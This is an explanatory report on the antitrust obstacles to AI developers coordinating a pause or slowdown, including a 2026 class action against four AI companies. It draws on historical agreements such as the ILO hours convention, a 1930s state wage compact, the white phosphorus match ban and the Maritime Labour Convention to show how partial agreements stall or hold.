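*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes the best-developed scheme for a pause among companies. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers are told, so that they can pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate the capability, add safeguards, and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

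Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) assesses the legal risk of the versions that rely on the companies.

| Version | Who commits to what | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Formal agreement | Developers promise each other to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
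| Shared auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers pauses | In between, since one company's failed test still stops the others' work |
| Legal requirement | Developers obey a law | Largely none |

Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for defection that help an agreement hold would also prove to a court that it existed. A vague understanding is legally safer but much easier to break.

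A slowdown agreement that avoided the per se rule could still be unlawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A developer that defended a slowdown by arguing that competition in AI is too dangerous would be making much the same argument.

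Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not parties to any transaction. The engineers could have made a similar argument about people who use badly built bridges, so the two cases differ mainly in the size of the danger.

Developers have a better argument in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), about limits on televised college football. The colleges had restricted output, but the Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule, because rivals cannot stage a competition without agreeing on some rules. It still struck the limits down. Developers could say that a shared testing program, with a pause as its backup, likewise provides something no company can provide alone. That argument would be hard to make for a general cap on the speed of progress, since companies already sell AI models without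 one.

Even a promise by one company can raise the question of whether rivals have made an agreement. OpenAI's charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead notes that a decision to stop competing could be unilateral, but the other project would presumably have to accept the assistance, and the two would then have an agreement that reduced output.

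### Two cases from the car industry

American and European authorities have both acted against rivals for agreeing to hold back a technology. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay equipment that would cut pollution from cars. The companies had agreed to share patents on such equipment and, according to the government, to install it only on dates they all accepted.

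Companies outside the arrangement helped break it. California law made pollution controls compulsory once the state had approved enough working devices. The carmakers had said they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In 1964 the state approved four devices from other manufacturers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then met the earlier date with their own equipment.

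The companies settled in the fall of 1969 without admitting anything or paying a fine. They promised not to agree on delays and to license the patents covered by their sharing agreement free of charge. In 1973 a federal appeals court held that farmers could not claim antitrust damages for crops harmed by smog, because the law compensates people for lost competition and the farmers were not in the affected market. People who would be safer if AI advanced more slowly are in a similar position, since their safety is not an interest that antitrust law protects.

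The European case concerned diesel cars, which can clean their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings. Between 2009 and 2014 they coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. Each company could then trust that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although all had the technology to do so.

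In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million for taking part in a cartel that restricted technical development. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on such a restriction, with no price fixing or division of markets. The EU's basic treaty explicitly prohibits agreements that limit technical development and makes them void.

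The European case is an awkward precedent for an AI pacing agreement, which would also restrict technical development. But a pacing agreement would limit the activity that causes harm, whereas the carmakers agreed to limit their efforts to reduce the harm they were causing. The terms of an agreement could blur this difference. A rule that members devote at least 25% of their computing power to safety research leaves each free to devote more, but if they also agreed not to exceed 25%, they would be limiting their efforts to reduce harm, as the German carmakers did.

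The Commission also told the carmakers which kinds of cooperation were acceptable, including a standard shape for the AdBlue filler neck. Similarly, AI developers could probably agree on a common format for reporting safety incidents without much legal risk.

### The lawsuit against four AI developers

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay and his rivals' first replies, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They want triple damages, a court order against the conduct and a jury trial.

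The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and hope to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They argue that subscriptions are worth less if the main rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would force them to (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

That loss would be hard to measure, because nobody knows how good the products would have been without the slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million subscribers pay $240 a year and a court finds that a slowdown made the service worth 5% less. Each subscriber loses $12, for a total of $120 million, or $360 million when tripled, and any one of the four companies could have to pay all of it. A frontier developer could survive that, so an order to stop coordinating would probably threaten an agreement more than the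 damages would.

The complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". As Stan explains, they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' responses as acceptance. According to Huamani, they also argue that the coordination began earlier, citing *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of frontier companies.

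Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. If courts accept that reasoning, companies will have a reason not to raise legal questions in public, and any coordination that continues will be harder for outsiders to see.

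The case looks weakest on what the companies agreed to do. Their public statements supported slowing down but set no limit, date or penalty. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and the companies will presumably argue that this one does not. Lehane's remark is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence. Much depends on what the weeks of joint work covered, since a discussion of how to give evaluators access is easier to defend than one about when to train the next model.

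When Huamani reported on the suit the day after it was filed, the companies had not responded to requests for comment and no judge had considered the claims. Class actions of this kind usually take years, so a developer considering joining an agreement can't expect a quick answer about whether it would be lawful.

According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

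### Lawful ways to slow down

A government mandate is the simplest solution legally, because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors. Companies can also lobby together for such a law. The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that joint campaigns for legislation do not violate the Sherman Act, even if the companies want the law to hurt competitors.

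The obstacle is political, since President Trump rejected calls for regulation in September, although he also said he would form an AI task force. A state could act instead, because the Supreme Court has allowed states to replace competition with regulation if they make that policy clear and actively supervise the companies. But a state law would not bind developers that do no business there.

**A statutory exemption** would let companies write their own agreement. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects joint research by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could exempt restrictions clearly linked to reducing risk, if they are temporary, public and open to review. He also points to a 2015 law that exempted the sharing of cyber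 threat information as a possible model for exchanging safety data.

Congress may not be willing to grant AI developers an antitrust exemption. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing in September that there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 already provides another exemption. It lets the President sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense and gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. It might cover an agreement to slow AI development, but only if the President supported the slowdown as necessary for national security.

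**Agency guidance** does not require a vote in Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and did not replace them. In 2026 they asked the public whether to issue new ones, and Felstead reports that several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. In 2020 the department told several drug companies that it did not intend to challenge their plan to exchange information about manufacturing antibody treatments for Covid-19.

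Such assurances only describe what federal agencies intend to do. They do not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so even a favorable review would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

Outside evaluators could run a scheme without the companies dealing with each other directly, but separate contracts with an evaluator do not remove the risk of a conspiracy finding. In 1939 the Court found a conspiracy among the film distributors even though each had dealt separately with one cinema operator. An evaluator that told each developer to pause because the others had promised to do so would be in much the same position as that operator.

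The arrangement would be legally safer if evaluators published their findings on each company and left every developer to decide for itself how to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep pacing this way, but in the middle range of risk they can also end up racing. Developers that cannot discuss their plans would find it harder to switch from racing to pacing.

| Route | Who could still sue | What the developers need |
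|---|---|---|
| Law requiring limits | Almost nobody, on antitrust grounds | A willing government |
| Exemption for certain agreements | Anyone harmed by conduct outside its terms | A new law, or a president willing to use the Defense Production Act |
| Guidelines or a review of one plan | States and private plaintiffs | Favorable federal agencies |
| Independent decisions based on public reports | Anyone who can show a hidden agreement | Trust without promises |

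An American exemption would also not change European law. The EU allows some restrictive agreements if they bring benefits that consumers share, and the Commission's 2023 guidelines are fairly lenient toward open, voluntary sustainability standards that let companies go further than the standard requires. To qualify, a standard whose participants together hold more than 20% of the market must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. The leading AI developers together would be far above that share, and slower improvement might count as lower quality.

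### Whom a slowdown protects

Critics of pacing suspect that it would protect the companies already on top, and economic theory supports them. Suppose four developers each have revenue of 10 a year and spend 8 of it on development. If they agree to halve that spending and keep all their customers, each one's profit rises from 2 to 6. If customers buy less because the products improve more slowly, and each developer's revenue falls to 5, profit drops to 1. The agreement raises profit as long as revenue stays above 6.

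Whether pacing is profitable therefore depends on why customers pay for better models. If progress mainly moves customers from one developer to another, a joint slowdown costs the companies little revenue and saves them a great deal of money, so it works like a cartel. If progress brings in new customers and new uses, a slowdown is a real sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh assume the second case and leave out the cost of development, so their model cannot rule out the critics' suspicion.

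Some of the critics' arguments conflict with each other. Trump asked why the industry's leaders would want regulation that he thought would bankrupt them, while David Sacks suspected they wanted it to entrench themselves. A private agreement among today's leaders would also be a poor way to keep out competitors, because outsiders would be free to catch up. Stan notes that the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit do not claim the companies' safety fears are fake.

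The terms of an agreement matter more than the companies' motives, because an agreement that raised profits could still reduce the danger and a sincere one could leave subscribers worse off. To show that they were protecting the public, members could publish their evaluators' findings and put the computing power they saved into safety research. They could also avoid discussing prices or customers at all, which would remove the clearest grounds for a suit.

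The hardest term to settle is how to treat newcomers. A law that imposed the same testing and limits on every developer would burden a small company more heavily than Google, and would be most open to the charge of protecting incumbents. Exempting developers below the frontier would answer that charge but make them outsiders, free to close the gap while the leaders held back.

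## Labor agreements that stalled while countries waited for each other

Governments can agree on limits without risking an antitrust suit, but they too worry about competitors that don't accept the same limits. In the 1920s this worry helped stall the first international treaty on working hours, even though many of the countries that did not ratify it already had an eight-hour day.

The Treaty of Versailles created the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919. The reason given in the preamble, as quoted in *The Race to the Bottom Revisited* (Menashe, 2020), was that a nation that fails to adopt humane conditions of labor is "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve their own. Governments, employers and unions send delegates to the ILO's conference, which adopts treaties called conventions. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it.

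The ILO monitors compliance and offers technical help, but it has little power to punish. Its constitution lets members take economic measures against a country that ignores its findings. The ILO first used that power in 2000, against Myanmar over forced labor, according to *The Adoption of International Labor Standards Conventions* (Chau and Kanbur, 2001). A government that doubted its competitors would keep their word could not rely on the ILO to enforce compliance.

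### The eight-hour day

The ILO adopted its first treaty, the *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention* (1919), in Washington on November 28, 1919. It limited industrial work to 8 hours a day and 48 hours a week. It needed only two ratifications and took effect on June 13, 1921, once Greece and Romania had ratified it. At that point it did not bind any large industrial economy.

By June 1924 only Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and India had joined them, and the convention allowed India a 60-hour week. Hansard (1924), the record of debates in the British Parliament, lists the reasons other governments gave for waiting. The Dutch legislature had approved ratification, but the government would complete it only when enough of the country's industrial competitors were certain to ratify. Belgium wanted the great powers that competed with it to ratify first. Finland pointed out that Sweden and other close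 competitors had not ratified, and said some of the rules did not suit Finnish industry.

Some countries ratified on the condition that others did too. By March 1938, 18 countries had ratified outright and four conditionally (Hansard, 1938).

| Country | Who had to ratify before its own ratification took effect |
|---|---|
| France | Germany and Britain |
| Italy | Germany, Belgium, France, Britain and Switzerland |
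| Austria | Europe's main industrial states in the ILO, and the neighbors Austria traded with |
| Latvia | Any three of the states that the ILO ranked as most important industrially |

France and Italy had both made their ratifications conditional on Britain and Germany ratifying. Belgium had already ratified. If Britain and Germany had done so too, France's ratification would have taken effect automatically, and Italy would have been waiting only for Switzerland.

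Britain had voted for the convention in Washington, but in July 1921 its government declined to ratify it. Thomas Shaw, a Labour politician who had chaired the Washington commission on hours, said the main obstacle was an agreement between the railways and their workers, which might not have fitted the convention's rules (Hansard, 1929). As Minister of Labour in 1924 he drafted a bill that would have allowed ratification, but his government lost office before Parliament could pass it.

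In March 1926 the next British government invited the labor ministers of Belgium, France, Germany and Italy to London, where they agreed on what the disputed clauses meant. Belgium then ratified unconditionally, and in 1927 the French parliament approved its conditional ratification. Britain appointed a Cabinet committee. That year the ILO's director reported that most of the other states "allege that they are waiting" for Britain, according to Hansard (1927).

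British employers had meanwhile turned against the convention, although their delegate had supported it in Washington. Their allies in Parliament said that ratification would gain British workers nothing, since over 92% already worked 48 hours a week or less, and that Britain would apply the rules strictly while other countries allowed countless exceptions. The government later asked the ILO to revise the convention, raising 13 or 14 points by Shaw's count, but failed to win enough support. Shaw, then in opposition, wanted to embarrass the government, but even the employers' allies accepted that Britain had not ratified and that most of its workers already had the shorter week. Neither Britain nor Germany ever ratified the convention.

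If nine in ten British workers already had a 48-hour week, ratification would have changed little at first, but it would have stopped Britain from lengthening hours later, as it did for coal miners in 1926. A country or company can be willing to hold back today but refuse to promise the same for next year.

There is also some reason to doubt the conditions that countries set for ratifying. Belgium had said it would wait for its major competitors, then went ahead without Britain and Germany. France introduced a 40-hour week in 1936 while its ratification of the 48-hour convention was still waiting for the same two countries. By the mid-1920s at least a dozen European countries had passed their own eight-hour laws, as Hansard's *International Labour Conventions* records, many of them without ratifying. Fear of competitors did not stop these governments from shortening hours, but it gave them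 a respectable reason not to commit to the convention.

### The northeastern states' wage compact

American states faced the same problem during the Depression. A state that raised its minimum wage alone risked losing factories to its neighbors, or to the South, where wages were much lower. John Winant, the governor of New Hampshire, and his allies tried to solve this with an interstate compact, a contract between states that needs the consent of Congress. In May 1934, representatives of seven northeastern states, including Massachusetts, New York and Pennsylvania, signed one in Concord, New Hampshire. It set common rules for minimum wages, mainly for women and minors.

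Each state's legislature then had to ratify the compact. When Walsh asked the Senate in *Minimum wage State compact* to approve it, only Massachusetts and New Hampshire had ratified it. Rhode Island had joined them by the time of the Senate Committee on Education and Labor's *Consent of Congress to minimum-wage compact* (1937). New York had set up a board in March 1935 to study the advantages and disadvantages of such agreements. Congress consented in *H. J. Res. 321* (1937) on August 12, 1937, more than three years after the signing.

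The compact had little effect, partly because the biggest industrial states that signed it had not ratified. Three small or medium-sized New England economies could not protect each other from competition with New York and Pennsylvania, let alone the South. States also had a legal reason to hesitate. In June 1936 the Supreme Court struck down New York's minimum wage law for women, and it did not reverse itself until March 1937. For much of that time, a legislature that ratified could not be sure that its wage law would survive in court.

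Congress made the compact largely irrelevant with the Fair Labor Standards Act of June 1938. The act set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour and required extra pay for work beyond 44 hours a week. It applied only to workers in interstate commerce, at first about a fifth of the labor force, but it covered them in every state. A Georgia textile mill had to pay the federal minimum even if the state legislature opposed it, so Massachusetts no longer needed Georgia's agreement. States could still go further, and 25 had their own minimum wage laws by the end of 1938, according to *State Minimum-Wage Laws and Orders* (Smith, 1939).

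Winant had turned to the ILO after the compact stalled, hoping that the United States would ratify ILO conventions as treaties, which the courts would find harder to strike down than ordinary labor laws. The federal act made that unnecessary in the United States, but no legislature could set common labor standards for Britain, France and Germany as Congress had for the states.

### Do countries undercut each other?

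These governments assumed that countries with low labor standards take business from those with high ones, and that others then lower theirs to compete. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, tested the second part on 135 countries over 17 years. They found that when labor standards fall in some countries, they tend to fall in others, and that this pattern is clearer in the enforcement of labor laws than in the laws themselves.

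An earlier version, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), covers 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. It uses an index of 37 kinds of violation of workers' collective rights, such as limits on unions and strikes, with separate scores for laws and practices. For each country and year, Davies and Vadlamannati averaged the scores of all the other countries, giving larger economies more weight. They then estimated how much a country's own score moves with that average, after allowing for income, trade, democracy and a general trend over time.

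India's and Pakistan's labor standards may each affect the other's. To separate the two directions of influence, the study used characteristics of other countries, such as their income and political systems, which should affect a country's standards only through those other countries' standards.

They estimated that if all other countries' scores fall by one point, a country's own score falls by 0.41. A typical fall elsewhere (one standard deviation) lowers a country's score by 3.8%. Each country's cut also gives the rest a reason to cut again, so if some outside event lowered every score by one point, the total fall in that year would be 1/(1 − 0.41), or about 1.7 points. By this estimate, undercutting makes a decline worse but does not drive standards all the way down.

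The effect was much larger in countries with below-average standards, where a typical fall elsewhere in the group lowered the score by 5.1%. In countries with higher standards, only practices fell, by 0.8%. Countries that had ratified the ILO's two main conventions on unions had better laws but worse practices. This supports the British employers' complaint that other countries would ratify and then ignore violations, although the data come from a different century. A developer in an AI agreement could similarly keep a strict published safety policy while its managers approve more and more exceptions.

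The result is less solid than it looks. When Davies and Vadlamannati allowed for each year separately, instead of assuming a steady trend, the estimate changed from 0.41 to −5.8, which would mean that countries raise their standards when others lower them. They argue that the yearly version is misleading because the average each country faces leaves out its own score, so within any one year a country with high standards automatically faces a slightly lower average. The objection is reasonable, but standards may still have fallen together for some reason other than competition. Also, the index measures bargaining rights, which Janz and Messerschmidt note are a poor stand-in for working conditions such as hours and safety.

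Other researchers doubt that low standards bring countries much business. Hyde's *A Stag Hunt Account and Defense of Transnational Labour Standards* (2004) lists about ten studies that found no general tendency for weak labor standards to attract foreign investment or raise exports. One of them found that countries with more child labor received less investment. Im and McLaren (2021) concluded that theory gives no reason to expect globalization to lower standards rather than raise them, and their preliminary tests showed no strong effect either way.

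These findings do not necessarily contradict Davies and Vadlamannati's point that governments may cut standards because they believe investors will reward them, even if investors do not. An agreement can therefore stall over a mostly imaginary competitive threat. AI developers may also overestimate what a rival would gain by continuing alone, though a rival's lead in AI is easier to see than the effect of a labor law on investment.

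### Does one ratification lead to another?

If countries hold back because their competitors have not ratified, each ratification should make the next more likely. Chau and Kanbur tested this with data on four ILO conventions and 97 countries from 1950 to 1992. They estimated the chance that a country would ratify a convention in a given year if it had not already done so, and whether that chance rose with the number of similar countries that had ratified. They defined similar countries in three ways: by type of exports, level of development and region.

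| Convention | Do ratifications by similar countries raise the chance? |
|---|---|
| Right to organize and bargain collectively | Yes |
| Abolition of forced labor | Yes |
| Discrimination at work | No |
| Minimum age for work | No |

Where the effect existed, it weakened as more countries joined. It appeared under all three definitions of similarity and after allowing for the passage of time, so a general drift toward ratification did not fully explain it. Income, openness to trade, education and political freedom made almost no difference. Legal tradition mattered more, as countries with Scandinavian legal systems ratified more readily and those with socialist systems less readily.

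The pattern fits countries waiting for their competitors, but it also fits imitation, since governments in the same region talk to each other and respond to the same campaigns. Export competition should matter most for countries that sell similar goods, yet grouping countries by region worked as well. *The ripple effect*, a later study with a new dataset, also found that a country's labor standards respond to treaty ratification by its peers.

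The minimum age convention showed no such effect, which is puzzling because child labor is a standard example of a practice that countries are afraid to give up alone. The data may end too early to show it. Only 59 countries ratified the convention in its first 20 years, but 46 more did so between 1997 and 2001, after the ILO had launched a campaign asking all countries at once to ratify its core conventions.

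Ratification is also an imperfect sign of restraint. Chau and Kanbur reasoned that if ratifying placed no burden on countries, there would be no pattern in who ratified, so the patterns they found suggest that ratifying countries do have higher standards. But *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights* found that from 1981 to 2011, ratification of the core conventions was associated with less respect for workers' rights. Countries with worse records may have been more eager to ratify, so this does not prove that the conventions do harm.

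### The stag hunt

Hyde, a labor lawyer, thinks people misread these failures as prisoner's dilemmas. He compares labor standards to a stag hunt, a game based on a passage by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, while any hunter can catch a hare alone. In Hyde's version, a share of the stag is worth 2, a hare is worth 1, and a hunter who waits for the stag while another chases a hare gets nothing.

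| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A hunter who expects the others to cooperate does best by cooperating too, but one who expects somebody to leave should leave too. Both outcomes are stable, so the hunters can get stuck with hares even though they would all prefer the stag. The earlier AI example has the same structure when the reward for racing against a restrained rival falls from 5 to 2.

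Hyde's main example is child labor. He argues that India, Pakistan and Bangladesh would each be richer in the long run if their children went to school, but that if only two of them ended the practice, the third would attract some investment that depends on child labor. Each therefore needs assurance that the others will comply more than it needs the threat of punishment. Retaliation would make little sense, because India gains nothing by sending its own children back to work when Bangladesh breaks its promise.

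Assurance is harder to get in a large group. With Hyde's payoffs, a hunter should stay for the stag only if the chance that everyone else stays is at least one half. If the others decide independently, each must be more reliable as the group grows.

| Hunters | How likely each of the others must be to stay |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 6 | 87% |
| 14 | 95% |

The laboratory experiments that Hyde reviews show the same thing. Pairs of players nearly always reached the best outcome. Groups of 14 to 16 had all fallen to the worst outcome after three rounds, and groups of six usually fell to it too. In groups of nine or ten, a leader who urged everyone to cooperate made almost no difference, although the players blamed the leader for the failure. Hyde therefore expects agreements between two or three countries to work better than worldwide ones, and thinks small agreements can build the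 trust that larger ones need. He later wrote in *Getting China into the Game* that players in small groups can cooperate without sanctions if they can communicate and watch each other.

Hyde limits his argument to practices that give a country no lasting advantage, such as forced labor and unsafe factories. But cheap labor made Bangladesh one of the largest garment exporters, and Hyde does not expect it to give up that advantage under an agreement without sanctions. Guy Davidov, another labor lawyer, objects that poor countries often can attract investment only by keeping labor costs down, which would make many more cases prisoner's dilemmas. Menashe thinks it matters little whether a case is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because trust, repeated dealings and a common standard to rally around help in both. The difference matters a great deal, however, to a country asked to rely on a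 promise, because a credible promise is enough in a stag hunt, while in a prisoner's dilemma the other side still gains by breaking it.

The wage compact fits Hyde's distinction fairly well. Low wages gave Southern states a real advantage, so assurances from the Northeast could not have persuaded them to join. Only a federal law with penalties brought them in.

The Hours Convention only partly fits the stag hunt, in which each party prefers to cooperate if the others will. Belgium, France and the Netherlands fit, since they had eight-hour laws at home and mainly wanted to know what their competitors would do. The British government, however, was still refusing to ratify in 1927, after Belgium had ratified, France had promised to follow, and the London meeting had settled what the clauses meant. Either it did not trust the others to enforce the convention, or its employers preferred to stay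 free of it. Inspections might have helped if the problem was trust, but more reassurance would have achieved nothing if the problem was the employers' preference.

Chau and Kanbur's results only partly support Hyde, who describes peer effects as the crucial variable in their study. They found peer effects for only two of four conventions, and not for the minimum age convention, which deals with his main example.

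### What this means for conditional pledges

AI developers' conditional pledges resemble the French one of 1927. Such a pledge requires nothing of a developer until the condition is met, so a developer can make it just as easily whether or not it intends to keep it. The difference shows only when the condition is close to being met, as it was for Britain after the London meeting.

The wording of the condition also matters. Suppose four developers are each 80% likely, independently, to be willing to slow down. If one of them insists that all three rivals join, its condition will be met 51% of the time. If it requires only two of the three, its condition will be met 90% of the time. Italy's list of five countries was a harder condition to meet than Latvia's "any three".

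Developers would also have to define their terms early. When ministers met in London in 1926, more than six years after their countries had adopted the convention, they were still working out what counted as working time. The British government had used the uncertainty as a reason to wait. Developers could spend just as long arguing about what counts as a training run or as verified restraint.

Finally, the members have to decide whether to count conditional promises. If Britain and Germany had copied the French clause, each of the three would have ratified on condition that the other two did. If only unconditional ratifications counted, they would have been stuck, like AI developers that each wait for the rest. If conditional ones counted too, the convention would have bound all three once the last of them ratified. An entry-into-force threshold would bind AI developers together in the same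 way, but only those willing to sign. Britain never offered even a conditional ratification.

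## Labor agreements that held with some countries or firms outside

The Hours Convention did not protect countries that ratified it from competitors that had not. Other agreements on working conditions did more for their members, and some lasted for years even though important countries or companies never joined. Four of the best documented concern matches, merchant ships, Cambodian clothing and factory safety in Bangladesh. Because all four succeeded to some degree, they can help explain how a partial agreement lasts, but not how often one does.

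### White phosphorus in matches

Matches that strike on any surface used to contain white phosphorus, and its fumes could rot the jawbones of match workers. In 1898 two French chemists developed a safer ingredient, phosphorus sesquisulfide. Manufacturers that switched to it feared losing business to competitors that kept using white phosphorus.

In September 1906 Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland signed a convention in Bern. According to the text in UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention* (1909), each had to prohibit the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. The import ban protected a Swiss factory at home from cheaper matches made in countries outside the convention, but not in foreign markets where it might compete with them.

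The convention created no inspectors or penalties. Each government enforced the ban itself and sent the others its laws and reports on how it applied them. This worked partly because a chemist could test any box of matches, so a member could tell whether foreign matches broke the rules without seeing inside the factory.

The convention also had no minimum number of members. It took effect on January 1, 1912, three years after the deadline for ratifications, for the countries that had ratified by then. Countries that joined later had five years to adapt. Members could not leave for the first five years after the deadline, and after that they had to give a year's notice.

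Britain at first said it would join only if every other country that exported such matches did too, much the same answer it later gave on working hours. The Earl of Lytton complained in the House of Lords that the government had known this condition was impossible, because the US Constitution prevented the federal government from making such a commitment for the states (Hansard, 1907). The government replied that its safety rules for match factories were working, with five cases of the disease in five years, two of them fatal. It pointed out that Sweden, Spain, Portugal, Belgium, Austria-Hungary, Norway and Japan had also stayed out.

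Twenty months later the government changed its mind. All the British match manufacturers had told the Home Office that they would accept a ban on white phosphorus if Parliament also banned imports of matches made with it. Britain had imported 10 million gross of boxes in 1907, and Hansard (1908) records an estimate that most of 4 million gross of them contained white phosphorus. Norway and Sweden forbade the sale of these matches at home but let their factories keep making them for export (Hansard, 1908), a loophole that only the importing countries could close.

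Patents were the other difficulty. Ten British factories used white phosphorus, and two or three manufacturers held patents on safe processes, so a ban could have handed them the market. Hansard's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill* reports that the Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, got the patent holders to promise licenses to their rivals at a nominal price. The law also gave officials power to ensure reasonable terms. One member of Parliament still suspected that the manufacturers supported the ban because it would let them form a trust and raise prices. Compulsory licensing did not disprove this, but it removed the most obvious way for a few companies to profit from the ban. Critics of AI pacing have a similar suspicion.

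Parliament passed the ban in December 1908 and Britain joined the convention a week later. Britain no longer needed to wait for the United States, because its own import ban protected its manufacturers from exporters in every country, member or not.

The United States never joined the convention against white phosphorus matches. The federal government doubted that it could ban the use of white phosphorus in factories within a state, but it could tax the matches. An act of the US Congress (1912) imposed a tax of two cents per hundred matches, which manufacturers had to pay by putting stamps on every package. The tax added 10 cents to a package of 500, enough to make the matches unsellable. The act also banned imports from July 1913 and exports from July 1914. The Diamond Match Company, which held the American patent on the sesquisulfide match, had given up the patent in 1911 so that its competitors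 could switch too. A review, *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996), attributes the end of the disease to the tax, the substitute and a lobbying campaign by the American Association for Labor Legislation.

The US import ban is still law. The version on the legal website FindLaw requires each shipment of matches to carry a certificate from the exporting country's government, stating that an official has analyzed the matches and found no white phosphorus. The US, the largest outsider, had in practice adopted the members' rules.

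The dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* show that 12 countries had joined by the end of 1914 and 24 by the end of 1923. Many of the later ones joined after the ILO recommended in 1919 that all its members do so. The New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) credited the recommendation with 13 new members, including China, India and Japan. Britain was itself outside the convention in 1907, and of the other holdouts it named that year, only Portugal never appears on the database's list.

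### Seafarers and the ports they visit

A shipowner who dislikes one country's labor laws can register the ship in another. Any country that demands better conditions for crews therefore risks losing its fleet without helping the crews.

The Maritime Labour Convention, which the ILO adopted in February 2006, sets minimum standards for pay, hours of rest, accommodation, medical care and the journey home. It replaced about seventy older maritime labor instruments, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILO, ICS and ITF Celebrate 20th Anniversary of Maritime Labor Convention* (2026). It was to take effect a year after at least 30 countries with at least 33% of the world's gross tonnage (a measure of ship size) had ratified it. The Hours Convention had taken effect without any of the countries that mattered most, and the tonnage condition prevented that from happening again.

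Liberia, the Marshall Islands, the Bahamas and Panama, which register many foreign-owned ships, were among the first to ratify the Maritime Labour Convention. Together with Norway, they met its tonnage condition by 2009, but the convention also needed 30 ratifications, which it did not reach until August 2012. It came into force in August 2013.

Each member inspects the ships on its own register and certifies the larger ones that sail internationally. Officials in its ports may also inspect any foreign ship, and can detain one with serious or repeated breaches until the owner fixes them. The convention forbids members to treat ships from non-member countries more favorably than members' ships. Ships from non-member countries carry no certificate under the convention, so port officials are likely to inspect them more fully.

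Detention deters violations better when more ports are in member countries. Suppose poor conditions save a shipowner $400 a day, or $146,000 a year, and a detention costs $100,000. If the ship makes 20 port calls a year, all in member countries, a 7.3% chance of detention at each call cancels the saving. If only 10 of the calls are in member countries, the chance has to be 14.6%. A country that joins therefore makes the convention harder to evade, even if it has no ships of its own.

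Oman became the 100th country to ratify the Maritime Labour Convention in 2022, when the convention covered more than 96% of world tonnage (Cyprus Shipping News' *Maritime Labour Convention reaches 100th ratification* (2022)). By May 2026 the Greek shipping magazine Naftika Chronika counted 112 countries, still with over 96% of tonnage. The later ratifications added very little shipping but did add ports.

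The United States is still outside the agreement, but American ships call at members' ports. The U.S. Coast Guard therefore inspects ships at their owners' request and issues statements of compliance that the owners can show abroad. As with matches, companies from a country outside the agreement found it easier to meet the members' standard than to dispute it.

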